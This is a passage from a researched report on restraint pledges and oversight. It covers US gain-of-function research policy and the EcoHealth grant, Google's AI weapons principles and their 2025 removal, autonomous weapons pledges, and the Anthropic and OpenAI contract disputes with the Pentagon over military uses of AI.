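A survey cited by Epstein suggests that much relevant research escaped review. Gillum and colleagues asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and 63 of the 361 who answered said yes. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood a confusing definition. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring, because either the respondents understood the definition and HHS was missing most of the research that the framework was supposed to catch, or the people responsible for safety at research institutions could not tell what the rules covered.

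### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-documented project that stayed outside these rules was funded by an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. The project examined the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats, and some of the money went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Scientists there combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested whether the hybrids could infect mice that carried a human protein. The grant became famous because of the argument over the origin of COVID-19, which is a separate question from how well NIH supervised the grant.

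The 2014 funding pause was in force during the grant's first years. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know describes what happened in 2016 in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account based on internal NIH emails. EcoHealth disclosed in a May progress report that its Chinese partners had already made some hybrids, and it proposed to make and test more. The grant's NIH managers referred the proposal to an internal committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function research.

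NIH concluded that the pause did not cover the work, but added a condition. If any hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified virus, the Wuhan laboratory had to stop the work and NIH had to receive a report. NIH later decided that the 2017 framework did not cover the work either, and renewed the grant with the same condition.

The condition resembles a threshold commitment, except that the funder imposed it. It specified a numerical threshold, a required action and a party responsible for reporting. But NIH could learn that a virus had crossed the threshold only if EcoHealth reported it, and EcoHealth depended on a laboratory in another country.

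EcoHealth's progress report for the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. In January 2023, the HHS inspector general published an audit that faulted both NIH and EcoHealth. The auditors found that NIH had recognized the risks of the research but had not monitored it effectively, and had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to meet the growth condition. NIH had also failed to follow up on the missing report, and it concluded that a virus had passed the limit only after reading the report. EcoHealth had been unable to get scientific records from Wuhan, and had charged the government $89,171 in costs that the grant rules did not allow. The auditors also found that NIH had improperly terminated the grant in 2020.

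EcoHealth disputed the most serious charges. It said it had tried to file the report on time in 2019 but NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH said it checked the system and found no evidence of this. EcoHealth also said it had hidden nothing, because its April 2018 report already included the mouse results. It argued that the experiment had measured the amount of viral genetic material in the mice rather than the growth of live virus, so the results did not show that anything had crossed the threshold.

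That last argument was possible because the condition set a limit of ten times without making clear which measurement it applied to. If the earlier report put the results in NIH's files in 2018, EcoHealth had disclosed them, though not in an immediate report, and NIH had overlooked them for years.

HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. EcoHealth said it strongly disagreed with the decision and would contest it. In January 2025 HHS barred the organization and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. The penalty was severe, but it came more than five years after the report was due, and after Congress, journalists and campaigners had spent years on the case.

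An ordinary grantee with a late report would probably not have attracted that much attention. Much of what the public knows comes from records that NIH released under freedom of information law and that a congressional committee published. Because NIH had decided that the work was not covered, the grant did not go to HHS reviewers, and the growth condition remained a private arrangement between NIH and its grantee.

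### The order of May 2025

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, to take effect on May 6, 2025. It dropped the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work and covered germs that would cause moderate as well as severe disease. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States while officials wrote a new policy. The domestic halt was supposed to last 120 days, according to the news report *Trump Pauses Federally Funded Gain-of-Function Research in U.S.* (2025), but the policy took more than 14 months.

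The order applied to any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven outcomes that could make research dangerous, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and a wider range of hosts. On June 18 NIH (2025) told its grantees to review their own projects against this definition by June 30. NIH would terminate funding for covered work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, suspend the rest, and allow no exceptions. In a memo, NIH asked scientists in its own laboratories to do a similar review and to work out how to halt their experiments safely.

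NIH staff disagreed about who should apply the definition. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that funds much of this research, drew up a list of projects that might be covered. Its staff then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a pause on the full list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints a statement in which NIH said the staff had acted "inappropriately". The statement gives only the leadership's side, but it confirms that the institute's own specialists had reviewed some of the suspended projects and decided that they did not meet the definition.

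NIH suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis. The group also reported that Memoli had written to the White House about another 172 awards that NIH might suspend. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. NIH had also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a germ.

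The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter of protest in July 2025. The society argued that the suspended work was already under close scrutiny and that stopping it would weaken the search for treatments and diagnostic tests.

The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, 2026. According to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented it as a step toward keeping his confirmation-hearing pledge of "strong and transparent oversight" of research. The policy bars agencies from funding research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if serious harm to society could follow. Agencies may fund research that has only the potential to produce such an outcome,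 but a new review body from outside the funding agency must first examine it and make a recommendation.

The policy also has stricter enforcement rules than any earlier one. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals are covered. If funded work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Privately funded work remains legal, but institutions that take federal money must report it every year.

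Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy's wording was so unclear that agencies could apply it too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

Little changed for the suspended laboratories. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July 28 notice, said that flagged projects would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies until November 17 to publish guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still described the projects as paused and told institutions to watch for the guidance. By then the pause, planned for 120 days, had lasted about a year and a half.

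### How much the definition decided

| Instrument | Work covered | Who decided whether a project was covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 pause | H5N1 viruses made more transmissible in mammals | The scientists themselves | No count |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or more transmissible | NIH, for its own grants | 21 stopped, 10 later exempted |
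| 2017 framework | Any germ likely to become both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | The funding agency, then HHS for projects it referred | 4 reviewed |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin, with seven listed outcomes | Grantees and institute staff, then NIH leadership | More than 40 suspended |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, with seven listed outcomes and possible serious harm to society | Scientists and their institutions, the funding agency, then an outside body | Agency guidance still pending in mid-November 2026 |

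Which fields could be stopped depended on how each policy defined the research it covered. The 2014 pause named only three kinds of virus, so it could not apply to tuberculosis projects, which accounted for about half of the suspensions in 2025. The 2017 change in definition probably also explains much of the drop from 21 stopped projects to four reviewed ones, though the weak referral procedure makes it impossible to say how much.

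Within each field, the people who applied the definition affected which work it covered almost as much as its wording did. In 2025 institute staff and NIH's leadership applied the same definition to the same projects and produced lists of different lengths. After 2014 NIH exempted ten projects while the definition stayed the same. The wording also allowed NIH to either include or exclude the EcoHealth grant. Epstein notes that some people disagree with NIH's decision to exclude it, but he considers the decision within the agency's rights because the wording required subjective judgment.

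The confusion also made it hard for Congress to hold anyone responsible. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, and by that definition he was right. Fauci meant research that required review under the 2017 framework, and NIH had determined that the Wuhan research did not need that review.

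*COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* (2021) calls for a more precise definition of which experiments raise safety concerns. A precise list of named viruses is easy to apply but does not cover new ones. In 2013, HHS had to extend its H5N1 rules within months when a different bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China. A definition based on the danger of the result can cover new germs, but somebody has to predict the result before the experiment. Some researchers object that nobody can do this reliably. Epstein answers that any rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on such predictions.

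Under the 2017 framework, no outside reviewer routinely checked the proposals that agencies had decided not to refer. The 2026 policy allows the new review body to audit each year up to 25 percent of the declarations that a project is not covered. These audits could show whether scientists and agencies are leaving out work that the rules cover, but the policy does not require any audits.

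## Google's and robot makers' pledges on weapons, 2018 to 2026

Project Maven is a US Defense Department program, started in 2017, that uses AI to analyze video from military drones. The department aimed to turn an "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence, according to Global News. In early 2018, news reports revealed that Google was supplying some of the AI, and many of its employees objected.

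By April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, according to The New York Times. They asked him to pull out of Maven and to announce that Google would never build "warfare technology". They feared that the military would use the software to target drone strikes, although Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, insisted it would not. Anticipating the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, they wrote that Google's history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart (Common Dreams, 2018).

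The number of signatures later rose to about 4,000, and some employees resigned. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports dozens of resignations, but International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* mentions only several. In early June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. On June 7, Google published its AI Principles, which included a pledge of restraint on weapons.

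### What the principles ruled out

Google set out seven general objectives, such as benefiting society and testing for safety. It then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
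- Surveillance technologies that break "internationally accepted norms".
- Anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Google added that it would keep working with governments and militaries in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Greene (2018) told customers in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* that the company would not support the use of AI in "weaponized systems" and would therefore pass up some government contracts.

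The employees had asked for much more than Google pledged. A missile guidance system clearly falls under the weapons clause, but software that labels vehicles in drone video is harder to classify, because an analyst could use the labels to find a lost patrol or to choose a target. Google could probably have argued that its principles allowed Maven. Ordinary cloud computing is even harder to classify. Among other factors, Google promised to weigh whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom, so a military that rented standard services would get less scrutiny than one that ordered a special system.

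Google alone would decide what the clause covered. The pledge provided for no outside checks and no penalty for breaking it. Google also said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned, which left it free to rewrite the list.

### What changed inside the company

Google left Maven and gave up the income and goodwill of an important customer. But it had told staff about that decision before it published the principles, so the employees' protest explains the lapse better than the pledge does. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after employees protested.

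In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications might have kept it from winning anyway, in which case it gave up little by withdrawing.

The internal reviews are better evidence that Google followed through. By December 2018 it had a formal process for checking projects and deals against the principles and had completed more than 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat. Some led it to change research on visual speech recognition and to hold back general-purpose facial recognition. According to Google's outline of the process, any team can ask for a review. The reviewers weigh likely benefits and harms, apply earlier decisions as precedents, and decide whether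 the company should pursue the project. If several products are affected, a council of senior executives decides.

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reported hundreds of reviewed projects and described three: a paper on synthetic speech, a hub for sharing AI models, and a fix for gender bias in Google Translate. All three went ahead with some limits. For example, Google published the speech paper but withheld code that could have helped people imitate voices. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* described a stricter decision, not to release an image generator called Imagen, partly because of the social biases in its pictures. Around that time, more than 200 employees worked full time on responsible AI practices, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

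So the reviews did change some products, but none of these examples involves a military customer. The number of reviews also does not show how many weapons-related proposals the reviewers saw or turned down.

Google also sought outside advice, announcing a council of eight academics, policy experts and executives in March 2019. VentureBeat (2019) described it as an advisory group, and Google (2019) wanted it to "consider complex challenges" and offer diverse perspectives, so the council could not have stopped a project. Thousands of employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

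Google moved its internal review team into the company's compliance office in 2022. Early in 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and Google restructured it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. The team had done more than 500 reviews in the previous year, BTW Media reported.

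### Military customers under the weapons clause

Google's military business grew while the clause was in force. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which replaced JEDI.

Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. But Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, describes it as supplying Israel's military and leading arms makers with AI tools. In *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck report that The Washington Post obtained internal documents showing that Google gave the Israeli military and defense ministry greater access to its AI after the Hamas attack of October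 7, 2023.

These sales may not have broken the pledge, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose cloud service is not to injure people, even if an army uses it to plan attacks. The documents show what Google supplied, but an outsider would also need to know how the customer used it to judge whether Google kept the pledge.

Staff at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, thought the contracts went against the principles anyway. DeepMind's founders had sold their company to Google in 2014 on the condition that the military would never use its technology. In May 2024 about 200 employees signed an internal letter about the contracts. According to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts*, which is based on a report in Time, they wanted DeepMind to investigate whether militaries and arms makers were using its technology through Google's cloud,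 cut off any military access, and set up a new body to prevent such use in future.

### The removal of the weapons clause

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted all four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that since 2018 AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that "supports national security".

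Google replaced the list with a promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweigh the risks. That balancing test, which in 2018 had applied only to the general category of harmful technologies, now applied to weapons too.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that it made sense for Google to update its policy to "reflect the new reality". By then, Google's restrictions had made it an outlier. Microsoft and Amazon had long worked with the Pentagon, and OpenAI and Anthropic had announced defense partnerships in late 2024.

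Critics objected most to the loss of firm limits. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argued that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law if an industry leader can suddenly abandon them. It conceded that nobody knew how closely Google had followed the old list, but said employees had been able to cite it when they objected to a project. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new wording on human rights "almost meaningless". In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi said the company had set a dangerous precedent. Lilly Irani, a former Google employee and professor at the University of California, San Diego, was more skeptical of the old principles.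 She said the US government had routinely broken the international standards they relied on, and spoke of the "emptiness of Google's promises".

Google's appeal to common frameworks is the weakest of its reasons. The US government's risk management framework, which Google cites as an example, helps companies identify and manage risks, but a company can follow it and still build weapons. International competition is a better reason to work with the military, but the 2018 principles already allowed a lot of military work. Competition with China does not explain why Google also had to drop its promise against surveillance that violates international norms.

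### The Pentagon agreements

Google withdrew its pledge in 2025, before signing its largest known military AI agreements, so it reversed the pledge rather than breaking it. Later that year, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Reuters. Google also made its Gemini models available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems.

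On April 27, 2026, Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work, as Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported. Classified networks are used for tasks such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The contract is secret, but people familiar with it have described some of its terms to reporters. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The Next Web quotes a passage saying that the AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. But Google cannot veto a lawful use, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. If these accounts are right, the passage states what the parties expect but gives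 Google no way to enforce it.

Google defended its agreement with the Pentagon in a statement to reporters, saying it was proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). On May 1 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

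Yet the internal reviews could still stop a weapons project a year after Google removed the clause. On February 11, 2026, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after the Pentagon had picked its proposal to advance. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. Companies usually advertise their ethical decisions. Google may have given a different reason here to avoid offending the Pentagon while it negotiated the classified deal, or the review may have been only part of the reason.

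The drone contest had a stated purpose, so reviewers could judge it in advance. A contract for any lawful purpose lets the customer choose the uses later, and on a classified network the customer does not have to tell Google what they are.

Hours before news broke of Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon, more than 560 employees published a letter opposing classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. They argued that Google could only be sure its AI would not contribute to serious harm if it refused all classified work. About seven times as many people had signed the Maven letter, when Google had fewer employees.

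A week later DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign to form a union, which Nolan (2026) reported would be the first at a leading AI laboratory. In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts, saying that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October over the contracts with the Pentagon and Israel. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had left or were about to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). Staff protest had ended a contract in 2018, but by late October 2026 there was no public sign that Google had changed this one.

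### DeepMind and the autonomous weapons pledge

DeepMind had signed a separate pledge, which Google never withdrew. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, announced the pledge in July 2018. It covered lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Signatories called on governments to pass laws against these weapons and promised that, until those laws existed, they would "neither participate in nor support" the weapons' development, manufacture, trade or use.

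More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the day it was announced (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The signers included DeepMind and its founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. The list has since grown to 5,218 signatures.

There is no public sign that anyone has checked whether signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) kept their word. The pledge consists of a statement and a form for adding a name. It has no procedure for signatories to report on their work, or for investigating them or removing them from the list. Many signatories probably had no connection with weapons, so they would not have had to change anything to keep the pledge.

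DeepMind's position was unusual because its parent company had not signed the pledge. DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory in 2018, but in 2023 Google merged it with its other large AI team, and the combined unit now builds Gemini. Google, which never took the pledge, therefore decides which customers get a model made by people who are bound by it.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried to use the pledge to influence the Pentagon deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, they never gave him their assessment. He also appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the pledge personally. Google signed the deal, and Turner left in June 2026.

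Turner argues that the deal appears to violate the pledge, because Google gave up its ability to restrict what the military does with the model. He thinks that signatories who stay should explain how staying fits the pledge or admit that they no longer hold to it. Whether he is right depends on the meaning of "support", which the pledge does not define. On a narrow reading, DeepMind would break the pledge only by helping with a particular autonomous weapon, and there is no public evidence that it has done so. But a company that makes general-purpose models could almost never break a pledge that narrow, however its customers used them. Turner's broader reading better explains why a laboratory like DeepMind would sign. He still cannot prove a breach, because the uses are classified.

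His account is detailed but gives one side of a dispute. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. But the Pentagon was demanding similar terms from every supplier and might have refused to make an exception even if Dean had threatened to resign. Dean had left Google by early August, and no public evidence connects his departure with the deal.

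### The robot makers' letter of 2022

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their mobile robots or help others do so, to review customers' intended uses "when possible", and to look into technical features that would make arming the robots harder. They did not object to the weapons that governments already had.

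The promise changed little for some of the robot makers, since Boston Dynamics already banned customers from using its robots as weapons and Clearpath had already signed the 2018 pledge. It was harder to keep for Unitree, a Chinese company known for four-legged robots, because its products were cheap and widely available.

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers at a joint exercise with Cambodia using a robot dog with a rifle mounted on its back. Observers identified robots at the exercise as Unitree models. Unitree has denied selling its products to the Chinese military.

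The denial could be true even if the robots were Unitree's, since the army could have bought them through a dealer and added the rifle itself. In that case, Unitree's promise to review customers' plans would still have failed to prevent the army from arming them. Sales records might show whether the company knew who the buyer was, but the letter gave outsiders no right to see them.

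## Limits on military use in AI contracts, 2025 to 2026

Most AI companies have a usage policy that lists prohibited uses of their products. The policy is only the company's own rule until a customer signs a contract that includes it. It then binds the customer, and the company can end the contract or sue if the customer breaks the terms.

When Google published a list of weapons work it would not do, it made a promise about its own conduct, and it could delete the list without asking anyone. A contract limit on military use is a promise by the customer, and usually neither side can change it without the other's agreement. But outsiders cannot enforce the contract and often cannot read it, and the two parties can agree to drop a limit without announcing it. A contract term therefore works as a restraint pledge only if the supplier also promises publicly to insist on it.

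In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly pledged, within days of each other, to limit military use of their AI. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic and signed a new agreement with OpenAI.

### Anthropic's terms before the dispute

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. In July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

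The fullest public account of the terms is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic gave the military a looser usage policy than its ordinary customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. (Anthropic's separate safety policy concerns the training and release of its own models.)

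Lin called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software could not intervene.

For more than a year, nobody in the department identified the limits as a security risk. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

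### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room to make an exception.

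Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. According to Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

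Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

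He did not object in principle to fully autonomous weapons. He thought they might prove critical to national defense, but he considered current AI too unreliable to run them. His reasoning implies that Anthropic could drop this limit once its models became reliable enough. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but the department had not accepted.

### The designation and the two lawsuits

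At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

One of the laws Hegseth used defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company. The written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had asked for a role in approving operations, and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner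 through the press". But on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in the district court in San Francisco, and the one under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court.

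On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court thought the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

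In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. By then Anthropic had shown that it could not interfere with Claude after delivery, and the government had stopped relying on the claim that it could. The government's lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version before delivering it. Lin answered that the department and its cloud providers test each new version, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model. That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic, which she traced to the company's public statements.

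The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority found no retaliation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

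At the May hearing, Katsas stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points apply equally to Anthropic's competitors' models, so they do not explain why the department singled out one company.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had given the company no chance to respond before the designation, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

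At last report, only one of the two designations stood, which let the department exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Even a loss in court would not have forced the department to keep Claude, because Lin left it free to choose other suppliers. In September, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

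### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI once had a broader limit than either of Anthropic's. Until January 2024, its usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported that month that the company had deleted those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. The ban was a published policy, so OpenAI could end it without negotiating with anyone.

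On February 27, 2026, the day of Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines" that bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI also published extracts from the contract.

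The limits in the published contract language are narrower than the red lines. The contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same condition.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The extracts only partly support this. They cite the January 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

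On March 2 OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through the purchase of personal data, which addressed the legal gap Amodei had described four days earlier. But the ban covers only surveillance done "intentionally", so it doesn't address one of Anthropic's worries, that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

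| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's agreement, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Supplier's view of actual use | None | Monitoring software and staff with security clearances |
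| Supplier's power to block a use | None | Safety software that OpenAI controls |

OpenAI has better means of enforcement. Its models run only in the cloud, where it operates and updates programs called classifiers that flag forbidden requests. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part in the work, and OpenAI can terminate the contract if the department violates it. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement does not allow. This argument is plausible for a drone that may lose its data link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected.

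The department's acceptance of these terms is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, although Anthropic had no ability to do so. Yet OpenAI openly kept control of safety software that runs while the military is using its models. The department seems to have cared less about a supplier's technical power than about who decides which uses are forbidden, and OpenAI had agreed to allow "all lawful purposes".

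Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating AI's dangers. OpenAI itself opposed the supply-chain label and said it had asked the department to offer the same contract terms to every AI company.

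Amodei dismissed the OpenAI deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked internal message. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologized for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views.

### Who should decide which uses are allowed

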